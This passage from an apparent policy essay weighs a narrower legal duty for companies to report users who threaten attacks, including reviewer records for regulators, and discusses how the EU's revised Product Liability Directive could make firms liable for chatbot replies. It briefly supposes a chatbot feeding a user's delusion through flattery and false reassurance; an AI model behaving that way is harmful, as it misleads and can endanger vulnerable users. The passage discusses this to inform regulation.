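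A narrower duty to report would reduce the conflict without removing it. A legislature could require a report only when a trained reviewer has found a specific and serious threat, and let companies delete the conversations of everyone whom reviewers clear. It could also require companies to record why they did or did not report someone, so that a regulator could check the decision after an attack or a false accusation. The duty would have covered the Tumbler Ridge user only if reviewers had judged her threat serious enough, and it would not help with someone planning an attack whom the detector had missed.

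The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and is due to cover products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It allows compensation for medically recognised psychological harm as well as physical injury. A company that could be liable if its chatbot feeds a user's delusion has good reason to check the chatbot's replies for flattery and false reassurance. It can do that without deciding whether the user is dangerous, so liability for a chatbot's answers is easier to reconcile with data protection than a duty to warn.
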